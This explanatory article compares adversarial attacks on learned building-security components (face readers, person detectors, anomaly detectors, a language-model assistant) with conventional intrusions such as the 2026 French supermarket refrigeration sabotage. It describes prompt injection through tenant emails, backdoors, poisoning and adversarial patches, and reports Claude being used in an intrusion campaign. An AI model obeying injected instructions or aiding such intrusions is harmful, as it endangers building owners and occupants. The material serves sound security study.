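# Attacks on the Learned Components of AI Security Systems, Compared with Conventional Cyberattacks on Building Controls

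## What the two kinds of attack act on

A building automation system is the network of controllers, sensors and software that runs building services such as heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting, door access, fire alarms and energy management. A controller is a small computer that switches physical equipment, such as a pump or a lock, according to commands and set points, which are target values such as 21 °C for an office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that the risk of cyberattack rises significantly as owners connect these systems to corporate networks and the cloud.

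Newer buildings use learned components for some decisions. These components get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, such as "unlock at 7:00". Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a face, so developers train a model on many pictures of faces.

Conventional intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to devices, accounts or networks through software flaws, weak settings or stolen credentials. An attack on a learned component exploits what the component has learned or interferes with how it learns. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

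### An example building

Consider an imaginary office building with four floors and 200 staff. It has:

- a camera over the loading bay, with a model that detects people and raises an alarm at night;
- a face reader at the staff door;
- an anomaly detector on the cooling plant, which is a model that learns the normal pattern of temperatures, pressures and pump speeds and raises an alarm on departures from it;
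- an assistant based on a language model (a model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply), which reads tenants' emails and can change set points for the facilities manager;
- ordinary controllers, with nothing learned in them, which run the pumps, fans, lights and locks over a building network.

Engineers usually divide such an installation into three levels. *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a management level of servers and operators' workstations, an automation level of controllers, and a field level of sensors and devices attached to the equipment. The assistant and the anomaly detector are at the management level, the door controller is at the automation level, and the lock is at the field level. The face reader fits this scheme poorly because it is a field device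 that contains a model.

### From a face to an open lock

During training, a developer gives a model examples, usually with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it makes few errors on them. During inference, the trained model receives new input and produces an output, as a face reader does when somebody walks up to it. The machine learning pipeline includes data collection, training, storage, delivery, the running model and its updates. Most of a face reader's pipeline is outside the building, with the vendor.

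Suppose Anna, an accountant, arrives at 8:10. The reader's camera, which is the sensor, takes a picture of her face. The model converts the picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists on file for the 200 staff. The closest match is Anna's own entry, with a confidence score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence score measures how strongly the model's output favours one answer. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean that the reader is right 93 times in 100.

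The reader then compares 0.93 with the threshold, which the installer has set at 0.80. Since 0.93 is higher, the reader outputs "Anna". An ordinary programmed rule sends an open command if the person is on the staff list and the time is between 7:00 and 19:00. The door controller receives the command and releases the lock for five seconds. Only the face comparison uses a learned component. The rule, the controller and the lock would work the same way if a guard had typed in Anna's name.

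Raising the threshold makes the reader admit fewer strangers but reject more employees. At the current threshold, a stranger who happens to score 0.81 gets in, while Anna, who scores 0.74 on a dark morning, is kept out. A stranger is also more likely to get in when more people are on file. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one employee, the chance of matching at least one of 200 is about 2 per cent.

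For the loading-bay camera, the same two errors are a missed intruder and a false alarm. For the cooling plant, they are missed tampering and a false alarm. An anomaly detector that scores one reading a minute produces 1,440 scores a day. If one normal reading in a hundred crosses the threshold, the facilities manager gets about 14 false alarms daily and will probably raise the threshold or stop looking. Either response makes it easier to tamper with the plant unnoticed. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both errors, and that trying to meet all its demands together leaves models susceptible to attack.

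### Where each attacker enters

The staff door gives a conventional intruder many places to enter. An attacker who works on the learned component has fewer.

| Step | Conventional intrusion | Attack on the learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Take over the camera and substitute another picture | Change the face or object in front of the camera |
| Model | Steal or replace the model file | Corrupt the training, months earlier |
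| Score | Alter the number on its way to the next step | Collect scores in order to copy the model |
| Threshold | Log in and lower it | No entry; the aim is to cross it |
| Rule | Add a name to the staff list | Mislead the assistant, if it can edit the list |
| Controller | Send an open command directly | No entry |
| Lock | Cut its power, or use a crowbar | No entry |

The two kinds of attack also leave different traces. If an intruder sends a command straight to the door controller, the lock opens although the reader has no record of a face, and a careful investigator can notice the mismatch. If a stranger passes as Anna with a score of 0.82, the records agree with one another and appear to show a slightly poor picture of Anna arriving for work. Investigators are likely to miss some attacks of this kind, so there is reason to be cautious about any count of incidents.

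### The classes of attack on learning

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, which would include the camera, the face reader and the anomaly detector, from generative ones such as the assistant. They sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Five classes of attack matter for a building.

- Evasion means changing what a model senses at the moment of decision so that it decides wrongly, with the model itself untouched. The attacker may use an adversarial pattern, which is a print, object or light signal computed to make a vision model err.
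- Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, or the training process itself, so that the trained model serves the attacker. It can degrade the model in general or change its output for a few chosen cases, such as one particular face.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that poisoning puts into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face reader with a backdoor might work properly for years and still identify anybody who wears a certain pair of glasses as the building manager.
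- Model extraction means learning a model's structure or internal numbers, typically by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Attackers seldom want the copy for its own sake, since its main use is in preparing another attack, such as evasion.
- Prompt injection means placing text or imagery where a language model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. A tenant's email about a broken blind could also contain an order to change the cooling set points.

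Evasion requires the attacker to control only what reaches the sensor, which anyone who can stand at the staff door can do. Poisoning requires influence over training, so Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult to carry out in the real world. A backdoor in the training data requires both, because the attacker must plant the trigger and later show it to the sensor.

The cooling plant may be an easier target for poisoning than the door. Operators of industrial detectors often retrain them on data from the running plant because equipment drifts as it ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training, so that the detector learns to treat those signals as normal. A later attack that produces the same signals raises no alarm.

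An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as access to it. In a white-box attack the attacker can inspect the model's internals, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only watch its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service, but at a staff door a person would have to present a face several hundred times, which a guard would notice. A patient attacker would do better to buy the same reader and practise at home, or to prepare the attack on a substitute model, since such attacks often transfer.

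Prompt injection, by contrast, is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, with no firm boundary between the manager's request and the tenant's email. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's form entry as a command. An attacker can inject instructions without using the assistant, by controlling a document that it will read.

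### Why older controllers accept commands from anyone

The chain from the rule to the lock consists of messages between devices. Two protocols, or shared message formats, are especially common. Brandstetter and Reisinger's *(in)security in building automation* describes BACnet as the favourite in the United States and KNX as found mainly in Europe and Asia. Both let one device read a value from another or send it a new one, which is how a workstation changes a set point. But the original standards included no strong way to check who had sent a message. Any machine that can reach a controller over the network may therefore be able to command it using the protocol's ordinary functions, without exploiting a software flaw.

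The omission was reasonable when engineers made it, because physical isolation served in place of a check on the sender. According to *Managed BACnet Guidance* (2025) from ASHRAE, the American engineering society that publishes the standard, a committee began work in 1987 and the standard appeared in 1995. Building systems then almost always ran on networks physically separate from the office computers, and few people expected attacks on an air-conditioning system. Li and colleagues add that installers ran the wiring without easily accessible sockets, and that field devices generally lack the computing power for full security mechanisms.

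That isolation began to break down in 1999, when the committee defined a way to carry BACnet messages over the kind of network that office computers use. Some owners connected devices to campus networks for remote monitoring, and a few of those devices ended up on the public internet by accident. In 2017, Brandstetter and Reisinger cited a search engine for connected devices that listed more than 12,000 reachable BACnet devices and 130 KNX devices. NIST's *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment* had already covered the weaknesses of the 2001 version of the protocol and the threats arriving through corporate networks and the internet.

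Building-control protocols gained security features slowly. According to ASHRAE, the BACnet committee published a security addendum in 2010, few manufacturers implemented it, and the 2020 edition of the standard left it out. BACnet Secure Connect, introduced in late 2019, uses digital certificates to identify devices and encrypts their messages with the same protocol that protects web traffic. A November 2024 addendum lets a controller allow or refuse an operation depending on which device requests it. KNX has also added extensions for authentication and encryption. But building devices may stay in service for 10 to 20 years, so a controller from 2015 with none of these protections could still be running a door in 2035.

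A secure protocol also does not fix flaws in the controller itself. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss laboratory with 27 BACnet devices from several manufacturers, divided into six mock sites, one of which uses Secure Connect. Security experts looked for weaknesses there during a hackathon in February 2025. They found hard-coded passwords and cryptographic keys, web pages through which an attacker could run system commands, and devices that crash on malformed messages. Marek and colleagues published only the types of flaw because the vendors were still working on repairs. The findings show that such flaws exist in equipment on sale, but not how common they are.

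Engineers know how to correct all of these faults, although a correction can take a long time to reach the equipment in a building. Errors in learned components are harder to correct. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, while no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Without such proofs, developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

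### Unauthorised action and wrong decision

A conventional intruder makes a system do something its owner never authorised, while an attack on a learned component makes a system acting with its owner's full authority reach the wrong decision. Someone who sends a command straight to the door controller bypasses the decision about who may enter. A stranger who scores 0.82 as a match for Anna gets the system to decide in their favour, and every later step carries out that decision correctly. *When Surveillance Becomes Intelligence and Risk Becomes Invisible*, an opinion piece in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, describes a system that "operates as designed" while its interpretation of the scene is wrong.

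The questions are whether an attacker can defeat a building's security by exploiting what its models have learned, without any conventional intrusion, and how the effort and damage compare with those of taking over the controllers.

Some attacks are hard to assign to one kind. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model to traditional cybersecurity, but acknowledge that many AI systems are vulnerable to both. An intruder who breaks into the vendor's update server and installs a face-recognition model with a backdoor has carried out a conventional intrusion, but its whole effect is on the learned component. False data injection, which means feeding fabricated sensor readings to a controller or detector, can also combine the two. An attacker on the building network might overheat the cooling plant while sending normal temperature readings to the anomaly detector.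 Replaying yesterday's readings depends little on what the detector has learned, but shaping the readings to stay just below the alarm threshold is also evasion.

Prompt injection is the hardest attack to classify under this distinction. The assistant's account has permission to change set points, so the controller receives the command from a legitimate sender, and the command would pass a certificate check. But no one with authority over the building wanted the change, which can accurately be called either an unauthorised action or a wrong decision.

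Even evasion has no precise boundary. Vassilev and colleagues define it as modifying an input, often too slightly for a person to see, to change a model's output. But their real-world examples include people who wore masks or held up pictures of someone else, which required no computation. Evasion occurs in ordinary fraud if such tricks count, but mostly in laboratories if the term is limited to computed patterns.

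## Incident reports of attacks on building controls

In October 2026, attackers sabotaged refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets through its controllers. This was a conventional intrusion, as the controllers follow programmed rules and carried out the commands they received, so the attackers did not have to deceive a model.

### The French supermarket attack

*Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers remotely triggered the defrost function of refrigerators and freezers on the night of 11 October. Ice builds up on a freezer's cold coil, so the controller periodically stops the cooling and warms the coil until the ice melts. A normal defrost cycle is short enough for food to stay frozen, but the food thaws if an attacker keeps the cycle going.

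The attackers also changed temperature settings. In some stores they reportedly changed the defrost set point to 50 °C, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d'Intermarché*. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, cites a newspaper report that a freezer's setting at a store near Bordeaux went from −22 °C to 150 °C. The freezer is unlikely to have come near that temperature. A technician there saw several settings change every second, which suggests that the attackers had automated the work.

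Amir Preminger, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Poireault that he thought the attack was deliberate sabotage but not sophisticated. He reasoned that nobody starts a defrost by mistyping a parameter.

The first reports concerned controllers from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Its AK-SM units supervise the refrigeration of a whole site. Staff use them to monitor equipment, adjust set points, review alarms and change operating parameters remotely (Doriane, 2026, *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*). An attacker who controls one unit can therefore reach many freezers. Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were either older models that no longer received security updates (the AK-SM800 and AK-SC355) or newer AK-SM800A units with outdated firmware (built-in software). Lazzaroni reported that the attackers targeted versions older than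 version 4.

Stores with equipment from Dixell, an Italian brand owned by the American company Copeland, also lost refrigeration. The first version of *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from France's national computer emergency response team (CERT-FR), listed only Danfoss products, but Poireault reports that the team also named Dixell and Copeland systems.

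### How many stores, and what they lost

Martin cites early counts from the French broadcaster BFMTV of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. On 13 October the finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, according to the Associated Press's *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026).

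The 700 stores did not necessarily all lose food. Dominique Schelcher, the chief executive of Coopérative U, said that 80 of his chain's 2,000 stores were affected. He said that most of them had prevented disruption to their refrigeration, but some had to throw food away.

Estimates of the losses are rough. Lazzaroni reported losses of several tens of thousands of euros at one store in Haguenau, in Alsace, and more than €200,000 at another. The French technology site Developpez gave an estimate of several million euros for the whole attack in *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs, à l'origine d'incendies*. Losses of €200,000 at each of the 700 stores would have totaled €140 million, so these figures are compatible only if most stores lost little or nothing. Associated Press reported that the Paris prosecutor's office was also investigating possible fires.

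### How the attackers may have got in

Danfoss has not confirmed how the attackers gained access. In March and August 2025 the company fixed three flaws in the AK-SM800A. A year later Claroty's researchers showed that an attacker could combine two of them to run code on the controller remotely, and that a compromised controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Reporting false temperatures is a form of false data injection, and it would also mislead an anomaly detector that got its readings from the controller.

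Old flaws in unpatched controllers are a plausible explanation, but Doriane wrote two days after the attack that nobody had confirmed that the attackers got in through any of the three. Flaws in Danfoss software also would not explain the trouble at stores with Dixell equipment. The attackers may have used several methods, including weak passwords.

It is clearer why the attackers could reach the controllers. Poireault explains that refrigeration systems are generally online because European rules require supermarkets to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal rises. The connection also allows remote maintenance. Doriane adds that outside contractors often manage the controllers, beyond the view of the retailer's IT department. If the control panel opens in any web browser, the contractor doesn't have to set up a virtual private network, an encrypted connection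 that only approved users can join, but attackers then face one less barrier.

Many installers had put the panels on unusual ports, the numbered entrances to a device on a network. Doriane points out that this does not hide the panels, since internet-wide search engines index those ports too. Many panels also used unencrypted connections, so a technician's password may travel in readable form.

Owners reacted quickly, mostly by disconnecting their control panels rather than updating them. *France: Internet-Exposed Danfoss Controllers Drop 71% After Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found 1,825 exposed Danfoss control panels in France on 11 October and only 537 three days later. Updates would have raised the share of panels running repaired software, but vulnerable and repaired versions disappeared at about the same rate.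 On the day of the attack, 74 per cent of the French panels still ran software older than the repaired release, more than a year after Danfoss had fixed the last of the three flaws.

### Further attacks and the American warning

A second series of attacks hit supermarkets elsewhere in Europe in early November. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (Hale, 2026) lists seven countries: Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026) reports at least nine. It also describes an attack on equipment from the refrigeration provider Coolworld, in which the reported temperature of cold rooms at the French national blood service was 110 °C.

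Satter and Stargardter (2026) report in *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* that French officials accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the October attack on 9 November. If the accusation is right, a state chose a fairly simple method against poorly protected equipment. The attack is weak evidence of what such an attacker could do against a better-protected building.

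Five US agencies published a fact sheet about the threat on 5 November. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the departments responsible for health, agriculture and transport. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) summarises the three routes in that the agencies identified:

- Authentication bypass means getting past a login without valid credentials, because the software fails to check them properly.
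- Code injection means sending a device data that it mistakenly runs as part of a program.
- Weak configuration means unsafe settings, such as a default password that nobody has changed.

A manufacturer can fix a faulty login check or an injection flaw with an update. A weak configuration may involve no software flaw, and the owner or contractor has to correct it.

The agencies warned that attackers could force equipment into continuous heating and defrost cycles. Besides spoiled stock, they listed fire hazards, shorter equipment life and harm to people who eat unsafely stored food. They also described a "denial-of-view" condition, in which operators can no longer see the current temperatures. They did not name a manufacturer, a specific flaw or an attacker, so the fact sheet usefully describes the threat but adds little evidence about the French case.

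Their recommendations include limiting set points and raising an alarm for any deviation. A freezer that cannot be set to 150 °C is safer even when the intruder has the manager's password. But this limit would not necessarily stop repeated defrosting, because each defrost command is legitimate on its own. The equipment would also need limits on how often and how long it can defrost.

### Probing of newly disclosed flaws

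A week after the fact sheet, the security company VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in Copeland's XWEB EVO, a system that supervises a store's refrigeration. In *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*, Johnson (2026) describes the XWEB EVO as one of four systems known to have been affected in the October attack. The researcher Valentin Lobstein reports in VulnCheck's *Code of the Day* that he tested the flaws on laboratory copies he rebuilt from the manufacturer's firmware. Each flaw gave him full administrative control, and some required no login.

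VulnCheck lists two of the flaws as under active exploitation. The evidence comes from decoys, which are computers that imitate vulnerable devices to record what attackers do, so it does not show more attacks on supermarkets. ThreatRoundup's *Copeland's Orphaned Fridge Controllers Got Probed Within Two Hours* (2026) reports that the first requests arrived less than two hours after publication. One source sent 125 requests aimed at one flaw, and another probed the other flaw four times. VulnCheck described this as opportunistic scanning and did not connect it with the supermarket attacks.

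Max Günther, a researcher at the security company XBOW, set up his own decoys, which posed as the freezers of an invented pizza chain. Johnson reports that attackers began probing them within a day. According to Günther, somebody apparently logged in and raised the temperature of a simulated freezer enough to defrost its contents. Researchers can use such decoys to measure how soon an exposed controller attracts attention, but not how many real stores the same people entered.

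Reports conflict on whether owners can patch the Copeland system. Johnson writes that patches are available and that older versions remain exposed. ThreatRoundup reports that Copeland ended software support in March 2026, that no version fixes one of the two probed flaws, and that the newest publicly downloadable software dates from 2018. Owners who cannot get an update can still disconnect the device from the internet, which Copeland recommends regardless.

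### An office building locked with its own key

In Germany in 2021, attackers took away a building owner's ability to change the settings at all, whereas technicians could later restore the settings that the refrigeration attackers had misused. The trade publication Dark Reading reported in December of that year that an engineering firm had lost contact with hundreds of devices it had installed in an office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. The devices communicated over the KNX protocol.

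The attackers came in through an unsecured network port open to the internet. They erased the programming of about three-quarters of the devices and then locked them with a key. KNX provides this key as a protection, and once it is set, nobody can reprogram the device without it. Because the attackers controlled the key, the engineers could not reprogram the locked devices. People in the building had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

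The engineers turned to Limes Security, an Austrian company whose co-founder Thomas Brandstetter had studied the weaknesses of KNX and BACnet in 2017. His colleagues eventually recovered the key from the memory of one of the locked devices. Without it, the engineers' firm would probably have had to replace the hardware. The attack required only ordinary KNX functions and a connection that should not have existed, with no need for a flaw in a login check or injected code.

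### The Target breach

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target often appears in discussions of building security because the attackers started with a heating and refrigeration contractor. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in February 2014 that they had stolen network credentials from the contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services of Pennsylvania. They reached the payment terminals through Target's network and took the details of about 40 million payment cards.

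The Target breach was not an attack on building controls, and the attackers did not need to send commands to any building equipment. Fazio said that it used its connection to Target for electronic billing, contract submission and project management, and that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. The case shows that a contractor's account can be as useful to an intruder as an exposed controller, and that separating business systems from each other matters as much as securing each one.

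### Cameras taken over as computers

An intruder may take over a security camera only to use its processor, memory and network connection. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying default passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites and internet services with traffic, which did not depend on what the cameras were filming.

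In a more recent case, which the security company S-RM described in March 2025, the Akira ransomware group entered a company's network and tried to encrypt its files, but protective software on a Windows server blocked the attempt. The group then found a webcam on the same network that could run programs but had no such protection, and used it to encrypt files on the other computers.

Camera takeovers continued on a large scale in 2026. Operation CameraSwarm, in August, involved about 14,000 cameras made by the Chinese manufacturer Dahua. In October, intruders got in through software that manages CCTV systems.

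An attacker could use a hijacked security camera to attack a website without affecting the camera's model for detecting people. Even if the attacker used full control of the camera to switch the model off, this would not exploit anything the model had learned. These cases are easy to confuse with attacks on learned components because many security cameras now contain such models.

### The common sequence

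In a physical attack on building controls, the attacker usually finds an exposed device or account, gains access, and issues a command that the controller accepts, causing a physical effect. The Target and webcam cases share the early steps but end differently.

| Case | Exposed point | Access | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Control panels on the internet | Unconfirmed; possibly old flaws | Defrost and raise set points | Spoiled food |
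| German offices, 2021 | Open KNX connection | No login needed | Erase and lock devices | Loss of automatic lighting and other controls |
| Target, 2013 | Contractor's account | Stolen credentials | None to building controls | Theft of card data |
| Akira ransomware, 2025 | Webcam on the internal network | Flaws in the webcam | Encrypt files on other computers | Loss of access to files |

The controller is the easiest part of the sequence for the attacker. An older BACnet or KNX controller may accept commands from any machine that can reach it, while a refrigeration panel requires a login but then gives the intruder a technician's access. Either way, the attacker does not have to find out what a model has learned or test whether a pattern works from a certain distance and in a certain light. The same command has the same effect on other controllers of the same type, which helps to explain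 how a few attackers could disturb hundreds of stores in one night.

The sequence can leave many traces. A controller may record a login from an unfamiliar address, and its settings may differ from the contractor's copy. Several changes a second are unlikely to be a technician's work. Thawed food is also evidence. But small controllers often keep poor records, so the US agencies recommend capturing network traffic where a device cannot keep its own log.

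Repair is laborious but fairly well understood. CERT-FR advises the owner of a controller that may be compromised to restrict network access to the maintenance companies, restore the factory settings, install all available security updates, change passwords and other secrets, check the existing accounts and then configure the device again from scratch. An update alone would not remove an account the attacker had created, while a factory reset alone would bring back the old flaw. Investigators should copy any logs before the reset, since it may erase them.

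At the end of this procedure, an engineer can compare the controller's software and settings with a known good copy. There is no equally simple check after the face reader at the staff door has accepted a stranger as Anna, because the reader may have exactly the software and settings its vendor intended and may still repeat the mistake.

### AI as the attacker's tool

An attacker can use AI to break into a system that contains no AI. A language model can help to find exposed controllers, read their manuals and write the code for an intrusion, even if the target is an ordinary controller with a weak password or an old flaw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. This is evidence that AI can do much of the work of conventional intrusion,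 but not that anybody can defeat a model in a building through what it has learned. The rapid changes that the technician saw near Bordeaux are not necessarily a sign of AI either, because a short conventional program could have made them. AI tools mainly affect the comparison by making controllers easier to break into, which would widen the advantage that conventional intrusion already has unless attacks on learned components become easier too.

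### Missing cases and uncertain counts

Incident reports are good evidence that an attack is possible outside a laboratory, but poor evidence of how often attacks happen. The French attack became public because refrigerators failed in many shops at once. If an intruder had raised the temperature in one cold store by two degrees, the manager might have called a refrigeration engineer and never suspected an attack. The change would be even harder to notice if the intruder also falsified the temperature readings, as Claroty demonstrated. Ordinary faults can also be mistaken for attacks. Johnson mentions a series of suspected cyberattacks on US military refrigeration units, and until investigators can rule out ordinary faults, it is unclear whether to count them as attacks.

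Owners may also keep quiet about attacks they notice. This is easier when an attack only causes strange lighting in an office for an afternoon than when a shop has to throw away food and explain its empty shelves.

Even with a complete list of attacks, a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows exactly how many controllers are exposed. Claroty's researchers reported 2,765 exposed Danfoss devices in August 2026, and Censys found 2,991 control panels on the day of the attack. Doriane's company, Onyphe, found 6,212 internet addresses in less than a week, but Doriane warns against reading this as a number of controllers because several devices can share one address. Decoys can inflate the totals, and Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* identifies this problem in counts of exposed refrigeration equipment.

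Published reports probably miss a larger share of attacks on learned components than of conventional intrusions, because when a face reader accepts a stranger, the log may show only a normal entry. The incidents above show that conventional intrusion can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites, but a count of published cases would overstate, by an unknown amount, how much more common it is than attacks on models.

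## Laboratory attacks on cameras and face readers

In an experiment, researchers know who is in front of the camera, so they can count wrong decisions that a building's log would record as normal. Such experiments show that evasion works against many vision models. How well it would work in a particular building is less clear, because the researchers usually choose the model, lighting and camera position.

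### How small changes add up

Suppose the loading-bay camera used a linear detector, the simplest kind of learned detector. It receives a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). During training, each input has acquired a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The detector multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results together and adds a constant b:

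score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then turns the score into a probability that the picture contains a person:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is also the camera's alarm threshold.

Now suppose an attacker can change each input by at most e. Changing one input moves the score by the size of the change times the weight. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by e and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by e. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, and the total fall is:

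e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The vertical bars mean absolute value. If the 10,000 weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values add up to 100. With e = 0.02, the score falls by 2.0. A person's score then drops from 1.5 (a probability of 0.82) to −0.5 (a probability of 0.38), and the camera raises no alarm.

A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, so a person would hardly notice it. Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because they raise it about as often as they lower it. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

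This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They note that the limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same as pictures get larger, while the total effect of the changes grows with the number of pixels. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, though people could still read the digits.

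### From weights to gradients

In practice, person detectors and face readers use deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps in between. These networks have no single list of weights for an attacker to follow. An attacker with white-box access can instead calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers also calculate gradients during training, but they use them to adjust the model rather than the picture.

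Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel in images of handwritten digits by the same amount, using the network's gradient to decide whether to make each one lighter or darker. This single step made a network misread 89.4 per cent of the digits, whereas a network of this kind misread only about 1 per cent of unaltered ones. Its average confidence was 97.6 per cent, so a high confidence score does not show that an image is free of tampering.

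They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this, reporting significant non-linear behaviour even very close to an ordinary picture, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear detector shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Attackers can allow for the non-linearity by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

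### Attacking a model that the attacker cannot inspect

An intruder probably cannot inspect the model in the loading-bay camera, but they can compute the changes on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. This often succeeds because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs or training pictures often misclassify the same altered picture.

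The linear detector shows how similar the two models have to be. Suppose all weights have a size of 0.01, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real detector's at 60 per cent of the pixels. Then 60 per cent of the attacker's changes lower the real score and 40 per cent raise it. The score falls by 0.4, a fifth of the maximum of 2.0, and the camera still detects the person. But if the attacker can change each pixel by 0.08 instead of 0.02, the score falls by 1.6 and the camera misses the person. A fairly poor substitute can therefore be enough if the attacker doesn't mind making visible changes.

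Attackers can also optimise an attack against several substitute models at once. The attack then depends less on the quirks of any one model and is more likely to work on an unfamiliar one.

### Patterns for a real camera

An intruder controls only the part of a camera's picture that shows their body and whatever they are carrying, but they can change that part drastically. In the linear example, a pattern that covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels lowers the score by the same 2.0 if it changes each of them by 0.5 in the right direction. This is why many adversarial patterns look like garish posters, while the changes in purely digital attacks may be invisible.

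A pattern also has to keep working when the wearer turns, walks away or steps into the shade. Researchers prepare for this with expectation over transformation. They paste the pattern onto many pictures of people, randomly varying its angle, size, brightness and sharpness, and calculate the detector's average score. They then adjust the pattern to lower that average, and repeat. They may also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and fine detail that a camera would blur.

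Printed patterns can still become much less effective. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to detectors making decisions in several stages. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes that might contain a person, each with a confidence score, and then discards the duplicates. If a pattern attacks only one stage, the others can compensate. Yan and colleagues therefore optimised a patch to lower the confidence scores, shift the boxes and disrupt the removal of duplicates at the same time.

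### Patches and clothing against person detectors

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made an early patch for hiding people, printed on cardboard about 40 cm square. They had white-box access to YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. When they pasted the patch digitally onto a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the detector's recall (the share of people it finds) fell from 100 to 26.5 per cent. Recall started at 100 per cent because the researchers counted as people whatever the detector had found without a patch. A patch of random noise reduced recall only to 87 per cent, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the body.

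The researchers also filmed people holding the printed patch. It generally seemed to work, but they gave no success rate, and the holder had to keep it in the right position. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

A guard can easily notice a person holding a bright square of cardboard. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt with a pattern that the wearer can switch on. The shirt looks plain black until a heater inside it warms the fabric. Within 50 seconds, a dye turns transparent and reveals the pattern underneath, while the shape of the warm area interferes with detectors that use infrared cameras. Long and colleagues presented the shirt in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision.

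The researchers first tested the patterns digitally on four detectors. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong result the attacker wants. In this test, that was the share of detections that disappeared when they added the pattern.

| Detector | Success in visible light | Success in infrared |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
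| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues printed the ten most successful patterns on shirts and filmed people wearing them in places such as a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. They report a success rate above 80 per cent, much higher than in the digital tests with visible light. Choosing the best patterns may explain some of the difference, and the infrared results may explain more if the reported rate includes them. The paper shows example scenes but does not break the rate down by detector or camera type, so the digital results are easier to interpret.

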